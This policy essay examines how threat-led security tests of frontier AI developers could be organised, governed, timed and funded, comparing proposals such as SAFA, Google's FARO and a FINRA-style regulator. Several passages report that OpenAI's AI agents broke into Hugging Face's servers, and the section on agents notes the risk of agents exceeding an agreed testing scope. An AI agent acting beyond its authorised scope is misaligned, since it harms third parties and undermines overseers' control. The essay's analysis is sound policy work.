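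Before such an agreement takes effect, the government must find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness, then consult the companies under published rules. The attorney general, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, must also find that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency went through this process in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

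A participating company gains a legal defence rather than complete immunity. If someone sues it under antitrust law, it must show that it acted within the agreement and followed the rules. An agreement to share findings and set testing standards would therefore not protect a side deal about prices or launch dates. The agreement also would not bind competition authorities in Europe, where the same developers sell their products.

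Theft of frontier models by a foreign state could plausibly count as a threat to national defence. But this route makes the government a sponsor of the scheme and gives officials a place in its meetings, so it would no longer be pure self-regulation. That might make the scheme more credible in the United States but less credible abroad, where customers may wonder what American officials learn about the companies' defences.

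### Lawsuits and legal privilege

A company's lawyers might want to keep a report secret because of possible lawsuits as well as competition law. If someone steals a model a year after a test, customers or investors may sue. A report showing that the company knew about the weakness the thief used and left it open would be strong evidence against it. Some companies might respond by asking testers to write as little as possible, which would make the weaknesses harder to fix.

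Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer could sue an auditor over an honest finding that hurt sales or the share price. Auditors are usually much smaller than developers, so they may turn down the riskiest work. Brundage and colleagues recommend a "safe harbour" that protects auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. It would have to be narrow, because a broad one could leave nobody liable for damage. Developers could offer part of this protection immediately by promising in the testing contract not to retaliate over findings.

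Companies often try to keep security reports out of court by claiming legal privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, or a related protection for material prepared because of expected litigation. Having a lawyer commission the report isn't always enough. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give an investigator's report on its 2019 data breach to customers who were suing the bank. The bank already had a contract with the investigator for similar work, and the court concluded that the bank would have obtained much the same report without a lawsuit. Capital One had also shared the report with regulators, its accountant and about 50 employees.

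A regular threat-led test would be even harder to present as preparation for a lawsuit, since the scheme would require it anyway. Developers should assume that a court may read the report. They can put legal advice about it in a separate document and keep records showing that they fixed problems quickly, which would be their best defence.

### The case for independent auditors

An auditor can read material that the public can't and publish a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI needs such auditors because many security details are rightly confidential and companies in other industries have a poor record of checking their own work. They want auditors to examine a whole company, because a favourable report on its publicly available service alone could be accurate but misleading.

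The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) measure how far an outsider can rely on an audit's conclusion, whereas RAND's security levels measure resistance to attack. An audit can therefore have a high AAL even if it finds that the developer's security is very poor.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What an outsider can conclude | What may still be hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Nothing was obviously wrong with the system examined | Anything the company concealed, and most of what it does elsewhere |
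| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | In the areas sampled, the company does what its policies require | Problems outside the sample, and skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The conclusion is very likely true, and major concealment would probably have come to light | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The conclusion holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Wholly new methods of evasion |

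The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as an early goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, it described AAL-2 as achievable by the middle of the year. It estimated that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. The levels are a preliminary proposal with very uncertain costs, and several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and could benefit from more demand for assessments.

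A threat-led test would fit best into an AAL-2 audit. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says and looks mainly at one system, which reveals little about how well the company protects its weights. At AAL-2, the auditor gathers direct evidence over months, and a simulated theft would provide such evidence. But a developer could steer the testers away from a forgotten copy of the weights, so even an excellent test wouldn't raise the audit to AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues accept that a specialist firm may do the security testing under a separate contract, provided that the lead auditor can see its findings. The lead auditor would therefore also read the full report.

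### OpenAI's outside investigators

OpenAI gave outsiders unusual access in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a research organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Their public report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), states that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. A similar statement would be useful in a threat-led test, because readers could learn whether the missing material matters without seeing it.

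The investigation's scope was narrow. Redwood Research explained that nearly all the data came from one week, and that the agreement with OpenAI excluded some related events before and after that week. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a press report that OpenAI had dictated the terms, and asked the company whether it had refused the investigators any information. Outsiders could ask that question because the investigators had been open about the limits.

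### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three researchers. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

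The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told in person, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they then stood. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, described removing sensitive details before sharing documents.

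Wang's case was about access to an executive's email. Wang had received the access for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove it when it was no longer needed, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident. All three denied leaking information about a new model to the press. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or limit outside auditors' access.

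OpenAI hasn't ended that work. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four outside assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by six Apollo staff and an agreement that lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. But in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to invite them.

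The public evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI punished anyone for being candid with METR. Only Korbak's account gives contact with METR as the reason, and OpenAI hasn't published the findings that might confirm or refute it. A company must also be able to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, particularly secrets that could help a thief. But even without proof of retaliation, some employees will probably tell assessors less if they don't know which conversations might get them fired.

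A threat-led test would put the control team in a similar position, since its members would have to discuss their employer's worst weaknesses with outsiders. Before the test begins, the developer and the organising body could agree in writing what those employees may disclose, to whom and through which channel. The agreement could also let them answer the organising body's questions without asking a manager first. If the developer disciplines any of them over those answers, the agreement could require it to give the organising body written reasons.

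## How quickly a scheme could start and repeat its tests

Supporters of self-regulation say industry can act while governments are still debating. So far, companies have founded industry bodies quickly, but there is little evidence that they agree on demanding rules faster than governments do.

### How long earlier efforts took

Four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. By the end of October, it had an executive director and had published its first brief, on red-teaming. More difficult work took longer; the forum published guidance on basic security practices after a year and announced its information-sharing agreement after 20 months.

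The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) may start sooner. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body on 14 July 2026, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (金融界, 2026). By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. But they were still discussing whether SAFA would test models itself, and the reported plans don't mention simulated attacks on developers.

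Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. It gave them about three months to hire external auditors. That is quick, but the commitment is loose enough that a company can meet it by signing a contract.

| Effort | Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMF (industry) | Founded July 2023 | Information-sharing agreement, March 2025 | 20 months |
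| SAFA (industry) | Proposed July 2026 | Launch planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027 | About 6 months, if on time |
| The Accord (government and industry) | Signed September 2026 | External auditors due by the end of December 2026 | 3 months, if on time |
| AI-ISAC (public) | Called for in July 2025 | Apparently not launched by early December 2026 | Over 16 months so far |
| CAISI's agreements (public) | First signed August 2024 | More than 40 model evaluations by May 2026 | 21 months |
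| CBEST (public) | Launched 2014 | In use from the same year | Under a year, not counting preparation |
| TIBER-EU (public) | Published May 2018 | Binding EU standards for tests, June 2025 | 7 years |

These efforts had different aims, so their times are only roughly comparable. Still, the only two that produced threat-led tests were public. ITPro's *Bank of England unveils cyber security framework* shows that CBEST already included threat information and realistic testing when the Bank announced it. The Bank could move quickly because it already supervised many of the firms it wanted to test.

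The European route was much slower. The ECB published TIBER-EU in 2018, the EU adopted DORA in December 2022, and the detailed standards for tests followed two and a half years later. But authorities began using the voluntary framework before there was a law, and the European Commission drew on their experience when it wrote the binding rules.

Public bodies can also slow down after they start. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the centre had no leader, according to Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026). An industry body could offer higher pay, but its managers might soon leave for even higher pay at the developers.

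An industry scheme would need agreement from only a handful of companies, and it could copy a method that already works. In June 2026 CREST published a framework for threat-led tests that financial firms can start on their own initiative. *CREST publishes guidance on Threat-Led Penetration Testing for Financial Services* (Healy, 2026) describes a process much like CBEST's, with at least two attack scenarios instead of the EU's three. Adapting the framework to AI developers might take a few months.

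Developers would probably take much longer to agree on who chooses the testers, who reads the report and what happens to a developer that refuses to make repairs. The FMF's members needed 20 months to agree on sharing information, which is a much smaller commitment.

### How long one test takes

The current European documents give most phases of a test a fixed or typical length.

| Phase | Length | Status under DORA's standards |
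|---|---|---|
| Preparation, including scope and contracts | Up to 6 months | Binding deadline for the scope |
| Threat intelligence | 4–6 weeks | Guidance |
| Attack plan | 2–3 weeks | Guidance |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks | Binding minimum |
| Red team's and defenders' reports, replay | Up to 10 weeks | Binding deadline |
| Authority's check of the reports | No set length | No deadline |
| Summary and repair plan | Up to 8 weeks | Binding deadline |

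A test takes 65 weeks, or 15 months, if it uses the full time for preparation and closure, the longer estimates for intelligence and planning, and the minimum 12 weeks for the attack. That doesn't include the authority's check or the repairs themselves.

British tests are usually faster. The Bank of England gives indicative lengths of 6 weeks for preparation, 10 for threat intelligence, 14 for the attack phase and 4 for closure. These phases add up to about eight months, but the average project takes nine to twelve. The Bank says the timing depends on how quickly a firm hires its suppliers, whether they are available and what the repair plan involves.

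If SAFA or another body opened in January 2027 and notified its first developer that month, a test on the full European timetable would finish in April 2028. At the average British pace, it would finish between October 2027 and January 2028. A body set up within six months could then take another year or more to produce its first result.

The ECB treats DORA's three-year limit as the normal interval for TIBER-EU tests too, because these tests take so much money and staff time. It calls them "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments".

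### How many staff a full round would need

The organising body's staff could become a bottleneck. Under DORA, the authority must assign each test a manager and at least one alternate. These staff check the main documents, approve changes and receive progress reports at least weekly during the attack.

Suppose the body wants to test six developers, each test takes 15 months and each pair of managers handles one test at a time. Two managers would need 90 months, or seven and a half years, to test all six. Four managers would need 45 months, which is still too slow for a three-year cycle, and six could finish in 30 months.

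A pair could also prepare the next test during the last six months of the current one, since the developer does most of the preparation. The first test would still take 15 months, but each later one would finish only nine months after the one before it.

| Test managers | One test at a time | With overlapping preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 months | 60 months |
| 4 | 45 months | 33 months |
| 6 | 30 months | 24 months |
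| 8 | 30 months | 24 months |
| 12 | 15 months | 15 months |

With overlapping preparation, four managers are enough for a three-year cycle. Eight managers are no faster than six, because with either number some pairs of managers have to run two tests in a row. Having more than twelve makes no difference, since every developer already has its own pair and one test still takes 15 months.

These figures are probably somewhat pessimistic, because an alternate on one test could lead another. But they also depend on having enough red teams. Twelve managers would need six red teams at once, each able to attack a training cluster. The managers may be hard to find too. The ECB expects them to have sector experience and skills in cybersecurity and project management, and few people yet have that combination in AI.

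Shortening the preparation would speed up a round of tests almost as much as increasing the number of managers from four to six. If standing contracts with approved testers cut preparation from six months to the six weeks in the British timetable, a test would take 45 weeks. Four managers, each running one test at a time, would then finish a round in about 31 months instead of 45.

A strict rota would also let developers predict when they would be tested. Once five developers had been tested, the sixth would know it was next, and its defenders might be unusually alert for months. The body could instead pick developers at random and allow the same one to be picked twice, with a rule that no developer goes more than three years without a test.

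### How fast the results go out of date

Leading developers release new models every few months, so several could appear during a single 15-month test. No threat-led scheme could match the pace of CAISI's model evaluations, of which there have been 40 or more, or roughly two a month since its first agreements.

A scheme may not need to repeat its tests for every new model. If the developer stores the new weights on the same servers, with the same alarms and the same people allowed in, most of the old findings still apply. Those findings become less useful when the developer opens a data centre, moves to another cloud company or replaces the system that controls staff access. Developers don't publish a full record of such changes, so it is hard to say how often a scheme should repeat its tests.

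Tests timed to release dates would also miss some of the models worth stealing. OpenAI decided in September not to release Astra 6.1 after it fell short of safety standards in internal tests, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). A withheld model's weights still need protection, perhaps even more than those of a model the developer considers safe enough to release.

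A three-year interval looks long for companies growing this fast. On the European timetable, the attack ends about four months before the final attestation. If the next attestation comes three years later, outsiders' latest evidence will be about 40 months old by then. Attackers' tools will have improved over that time, even if the developer has changed nothing.

AI development may also speed up. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe a report suggesting that AI has dramatically sped up Anthropic's own development, and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI. Some people think AI could train a more powerful successor by itself as early as next summer. Hashim and colleagues argue it is too soon to give up on policy. But if the earliest forecasts are right, a first result in April 2028 would come too late to help, so a new scheme should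 begin with something smaller than a full test.

### Small tests between the big ones

A critic quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* called CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments", although 13 of them had found 469 attack tactics that worked. The critic wanted firms to combine CBEST with automated tests of individual defences and to keep monitoring their risks and repairs.

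A developer could run many such checks every month. A tester might try to copy out a dummy file, log in with a former employee's password or use a test account set up to look stolen, to see whether an alarm goes off. These checks would quickly reveal a repair that had stopped working. The organising body could choose the dates and receive the results directly, so the developer couldn't report only the successes.

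But small tests, like other checks of one system at a time, could miss a gap between defences that each work well on their own. Defenders may also learn to recognise a monthly test. These checks could justify running full tests less often, but they couldn't replace them.

### Testing after major changes

Security incidents can already prompt a test in Britain. An AI scheme could add other triggers, such as a new data centre, a move to another cloud company or a new system for controlling access to the weights. The organising body would need to define these in advance, because a developer might otherwise decide that none of its changes was major enough to require a test.

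A test triggered by a change could cover only the part that had changed. With contracts already in place, the testers might spend two weeks on the scope, two on the plan, four on the attack and four on the report. One pair of managers could run about four of these 12-week tests a year. To keep some surprise, the body could wait a random period of up to three months after the change before starting the test, though a new weakness would then stay open longer.

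Reusing scenarios would save less time. Even if one threat report served every developer and testers skipped the intelligence phase, a 65-week test would be only six weeks shorter. Developers might also warn each other about a scenario that testers had already used.

Pooled tests could remove more duplicate work. The European Commission's rules let several financial firms take part in one test when they use the same technology supplier, and at least one scenario must cover that supplier's systems. Two developers that rent servers from the same cloud company could also share a test, if the cloud company consented. But the ECB recommends limiting the number of parties because coordination soon becomes difficult. Rival developers would also have to keep their separate findings from each other.

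### What AI agents could speed up

AI agents can now carry out real intrusions. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Agents could therefore help a red team search for exposed systems, try known weaknesses and repeat an attack after each repair. They would be especially useful for the monthly checks, which a human team might find too dull or expensive to do well.

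Agents would have less effect on the length of a full test. If they halved the time for threat intelligence, planning, the attack, and the reports and replay, a 65-week test would still take almost 50 weeks, because preparation and the final repair plan would still take 34. Agents also can't enter a building or judge how an engineer might respond to a bribe. And a faster attack isn't always more realistic, since a state may move slowly for months to avoid setting off alarms.

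The Hugging Face break-in also shows why agents would need strict limits. On a developer's live network, an agent that exceeded the agreed scope could interrupt a training run or attack a supplier that had not consented. The testers could restrict which systems the agent can reach and require a person to approve each step that might do damage, although both measures would reduce the time saved.

If a red team testing Anthropic used an OpenAI model as its agent through OpenAI's ordinary online service, details of Anthropic's weaknesses would pass through a competitor's servers. The testers could avoid this by running a model with publicly available weights on Anthropic's premises. That model might be less capable than the best ones, so a failed attack would be weaker evidence that the defences could stop a state with better tools.

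## Who would control and pay for the body

The companies that set up an organising body would decide what a red team could attack and how long its funding would last, so they would have many chances to make their own tests easier. Bending a body's rules or judgments towards the interests of the companies it checks is called capture. It can happen without dishonesty, because a developer may sincerely believe that an attack is too dangerous to simulate when it is also the attack most likely to succeed.

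### Five routes to capture

The founding developers write the first rules before anyone else has joined. They might let testers attack the servers that answer customers but not the research clusters, where engineers keep early copies of new models. Every founder has research clusters and doesn't want outsiders to interrupt its experiments, so none would object. The testers would then never try to steal a model from the research clusters, which may be the easiest place to steal one.

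The founders also pay. Suppose six developers each contribute $5 million a year to a $30 million budget. If one leaves, the body loses a sixth of its income. Its managers can reduce that risk by approving a six-week attack instead of a twelve-week one, or by dropping the attempt to enter a building. If fees depend on a company's size, the largest developer has even more influence.

Many of the body's staff would come from the developers, because few other people understand training clusters, and some would hope to return to those companies. They might rate a weakness as minor because their last employer had tolerated the same one for years. A developer will probably repair the weaknesses rated serious first and may not repair the minor ones.

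The founders could decide who counts as a frontier developer, as four companies did when they formed the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in 2023. It admitted only companies that developed frontier models "as defined by the Forum", according to Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*. A narrow definition could exclude a partner that holds a copy of a member's weights, leaving thieves an untested target. And if a model counts as "frontier" only once someone has evaluated the finished version, the scheme might not protect its weights during months of training.

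Members of a voluntary body can also leave, and the threat of leaving may be enough to win concessions. A developer about to launch a model could ask to postpone its test by six months and hint that it will resign if refused. With so few members, the body might agree rather than risk not testing the model at all.

### Google's framework and Hassabis's essay

Several proposals for an AI standards body appeared in 2026, and they differ in how many of these routes they leave open. Google published its proposal on 25 June in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, where Walker (2026), its president of global affairs, called for an industry-backed organisation under federal oversight.

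Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls the body a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Industry would fund it, and its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, in proportions that Google doesn't specify. A federal agency, such as the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department, would supervise it. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. At first, a frontier model could be defined as one whose training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Either a federal standards agency or the FARO would then replace this threshold with a test of dangerous capabilities, so members might help decide which companies belong.

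The plan covers the security of weights only indirectly. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, including how it protects unreleased weights from tampering and theft. An outside auditor would check every year whether the developer had followed its framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it.

Google also wants auditors to work from a predefined set of documents and to let companies respond to findings before a report becomes final. The reports would go to the FARO in confidence. These rules are a sensible way to protect trade secrets in an audit of paperwork, but they would weaken a threat-led test. A developer could leave a forgotten server off the agreed list, and the final report might describe the repaired defences instead of the ones the attackers beat. The organising body could avoid the second problem by recording the original finding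 alongside the repair.

Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* criticizes Google more broadly for helping to decide what counts as an AI problem. In security testing, this power might matter more than any vote on an individual test, because red teams would not test for dangers that the rules leave out.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed on 14 July that developers voluntarily share models with a federally overseen standards body up to 30 days before release, to be tested for cyber, biological and other dangers. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them could become a condition of releasing a frontier model in the United States. Industry would provide most of the funding. Hassabis also told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the board (*Google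 DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

These tests would examine the models, not their developers' defences. Hassabis mentions "strong internal cybersecurity" and the vetting of key staff only as good practices that the body would encourage.

### The Treasury-backed plan and SAFA

Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar body. According to Kahn's (2026) summary of the report in *A FINRA for AI?*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and the president's chief of staff was reviewing it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets, would supervise the new body.

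The plan then stalled. 李 reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

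By mid-September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were openly working together on a standards body. OpenAI confirmed that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information reported that the planned body, SAFA, would have no government oversight.

SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards. 金融界 reports that it would also set qualifications for people who audit both the developers and their models. This is the planned function closest to a threat-led test, since the same qualifications could cover red teams. The incident rules and security standards could also apply to stolen weights, but the reported plans mostly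 concern models.

Some members of the working group wanted SAFA to test models directly, because they thought CAISI might not have the resources to keep up. The group had not decided whether SAFA should do this, or how the two bodies would divide the work.

Names under discussion for the leading positions included:

- Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, whom the companies had reportedly approached about becoming chief executive;
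- Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden;
- Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state;
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor.

The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Some people on the list had not heard from the group. Both have useful expertise, but their positions show how hard it is to find experts without industry ties. METR is already one of OpenAI's outside assessors, and SAFA would help decide which assessors qualify.

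Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, were not expected to be in the first round of assessments. If their models became capable enough, they might later have to meet SAFA standards that the founders had already written.

SAFA's founders hoped to open it by early 2027, and it doesn't appear to have launched as of early December 2026. Its membership rules, enforcement powers and budget seem to be unsettled or unpublished. Six companies signed the Accord five days after The Information's report, and it is unclear how the Accord has affected the plan for SAFA.

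| Proposal | Government's role | Money and control | Security of weights | Model behaviour and capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's FARO, June | A federal agency supervises | Industry money, mixed board | Yearly audit against the developer's own framework | Shared benchmarks for dangerous capabilities |
| Hassabis's standards body, July | Federal oversight | Mostly industry money, independent majority | Encouraged but not tested | Tests before release |
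| Treasury-backed plan, July | The SEC supervises | Similar to the US brokers' regulator | No details in public reports | A standards body for frontier models |
| SAFA, September | None | Three founding developers, no published budget | Possibly through security standards and incident reports | Support for outside tests before release |

### How the brokers' self-regulator works

Most of these plans are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, watches the markets for manipulation and licenses people who sell securities. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and overseen by the SEC.

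FINRA's members can't escape its rules by resigning, because a brokerage generally needs to be a member to do business with the public. FINRA also has thousands of members, so losing one barely affects its budget. A body with a handful of AI developers would have neither advantage unless a law made membership compulsory.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, according to Thomas. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a member, while industry governors must work for a member or have done so recently. If everyone votes, the industry governors can win 12 to 10 by persuading only two public governors.

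The SEC has final authority over FINRA's rules. FINRA submits most new rules for public comment and SEC approval, and the SEC may add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them. It rarely does so, but the possibility gives FINRA a reason to propose rules the SEC will accept. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

Critics think FINRA is too lenient despite this supervision. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of putting the brokers who fund it ahead of investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. An AI developer could likewise choose to pay a fine rather than repair a data centre.

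FINRA can also label high-risk firms "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA hadn't applied the label to any firm in the label's first year, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it based on public records. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding fault, and one year is a short trial. Still, the example shows that a body can be reluctant to use a penalty available to it.

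### Thomas's version for AI

Thomas proposed a similar regulator for AI in April, before the companies published their plans, and later worked out who should control it. The regulator would be a supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) with compulsory membership.

Developers would elect the industry members of the body's board rather than each holding a seat. Thomas argues that a director who needs votes from several companies will find it harder to push for a rule that suits only one of them. The effect depends on how they vote. If six developers elect three directors and each casts three votes, one per seat, any four that agree can win every seat. If each casts only one vote, any two that agree can secure a seat. The single vote would better protect a minority, such as developers of open models, if the body admitted them.

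Independent directors would outnumber industry directors by two or three. They would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas wants people with good judgment and experience of tough oversight, and thinks the board doesn't need the famous scientists Hassabis has in mind. On a board overseeing threat-led tests, a former intelligence official or bank supervisor might well be more useful than a leading AI researcher.

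A new independent director would need the approval of most industry directors as well as most independent ones. This should keep out people the companies don't respect, but it would also let the companies keep out anyone they fear. On a board with four industry directors, two could block a candidate. The supervising agency could veto the board's choice, but Thomas gives it no power to appoint someone the industry had rejected. Blocking would be less attractive if the agency filled the seat after a deadline.

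A levy on companies that provide computing power would fund the body, and those companies would pass the cost on to all their customers. No single developer could therefore cause a crisis by withholding its fee. A levy of 0.05 percent on $200 billion of computing sales, for example, would raise $100 million a year, slightly less than the nuclear industry's INPO spends. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate so that neither the industry nor the agency could underfund the body or let it grow without limit.

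Some of the largest computing providers, including Google and Microsoft, also develop AI. The law imposing the levy would have to count the computing power they supply to themselves, or they would pay less than developers who rent theirs. A voluntary body could ask for such a contribution but couldn't impose it.

The strongest part of the design is the agency's power to act when the body doesn't. If developers excluded backup copies of weights from the tests, for example, the agency could ask the body for a rule on backups by a fixed date. If the body missed the date or wrote an inadequate rule, the agency could write the rule itself. This would give developers a reason to propose a workable rule early, while they still had the most influence over its wording.

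An agency with this power could also abuse it. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas expects any supervisor to follow the party in power. The proposed limits include public comment, written reasons and court review. Thomas would build the supervisor from part of CAISI rather than the SEC, which knows how to oversee self-regulators but lacks technical expertise and facilities for secret work. CAISI had no leader in November, which is a practical problem for that plan.

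Thomas designed the body mainly to evaluate models and audit how developers build and monitor them. Its rules would need a separate section on attacks against developers' systems. The same structure could govern that work, as long as the law explicitly gave the body the right to test security.

### The developers' best case

Besides expertise and money, developers can offer each other some protection from competitive pressure. A common standard would help any developer that wants better security but fears losing time to a rival with weaker defences. Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reports a similar argument from Google DeepMind and Anthropic that fast-changing industry practices, alongside government oversight, could prevent a "race to the bottom".

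SAFA, as reported, leaves out government oversight. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* argued that voluntary commitments were not enough and called for a lasting federal framework. By September, OpenAI was working on a body without such a framework.

The developers can answer that they asked for government involvement and the White House told them to agree among themselves first. Waiting for a law would leave them with no common tests. That is a good reason to start with the current arrangement, but not to make it permanent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Kahn quotes, accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but wants independent audits and a precise plan for making the rules compulsory. The founders could write such a plan into SAFA's charter, with a date by which they would hand over their majority or accept a public supervisor.

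### The charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, rejects the idea that a few dominant companies should write the rules for everyone. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but calls the large developers' plan a "cartel". Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, has made a similar charge, according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026).

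Gomez's main example is bond ratings. In 1975 the SEC needed reliable ratings and officially recognised three rating agencies, without publishing criteria for how others could qualify. There were still only three 25 years later. Bond issuers paid for the ratings, and the agencies later gave top grades to mortgage securities that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. Gomez also cites a 1985 exemption from European competition law, which car manufacturers had sought by arguing that they needed to control who sold and serviced their complex vehicles.

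A security scheme could repeat both mistakes. If SAFA approved only three testing firms and customers began to demand its attestation, a smaller developer might wait months for a test while the founders advertised their attestations. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security staff to handle a complicated certification process, which start-ups would find much harder.

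Cohere competes with the founders, so it has an interest in weaker barriers. The history of rating agencies also doesn't show that a government supervisor would solve the problem, since the SEC itself created the closed list of agencies. Written criteria and a right of appeal, which would help in an antitrust case, would also address much of Cohere's objection, especially if the body had a deadline for testing new applicants. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would spare most start-ups, though a developer might still want an attestation if its customers expected one.

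The charge of forming a cartel is stronger against some of the wider powers in these plans. Hassabis suggests that the standards body might coordinate a slowdown in AI development if the danger became serious enough. A slowdown may be justified, but it would restrict what competitors produce, whereas a test of whether someone can copy a file does not. A body that only organised security tests would therefore be easier to defend against the charge.

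### What open-model developers fear

Developers of open models worry that the companies writing the rules will treat secrecy as the only form of safety. A rule requiring every member to keep its weights secret would effectively ban their way of working. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley's defence of open AI models* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that 77 companies, investors and foundations signed a letter in July defending open-weight models, arguing that they make AI cheaper and give users more control.

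The dispute is not simply between founders and outsiders. Google and OpenAI signed the letter, as did Meta and Nvidia. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports that Anthropic did not sign, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that open models widen access and strengthen competition.

A threat-led test of whether someone could steal a published model's weights would make little sense, because anyone can download them. Open-model developers still face other threats. A thief might take an unreleased model that its developer has decided is too dangerous to publish, or an intruder might tamper with a model during training and corrupt the copy that every later user receives. The scheme could exempt published weights and test for these threats instead.

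Hassabis would give the open-source community seats on the board. Thomas would leave companies that deploy open-weight models outside the self-regulatory organization and have the government supervisor write their rules. This would stop competitors from writing rules against open models, but the companies would have no vote and would depend heavily on the supervisor's goodwill. A seat would be more useful for security testing, because someone needs to notice when a proposed rule makes sense only for models whose weights are secret.

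### Who else could pay

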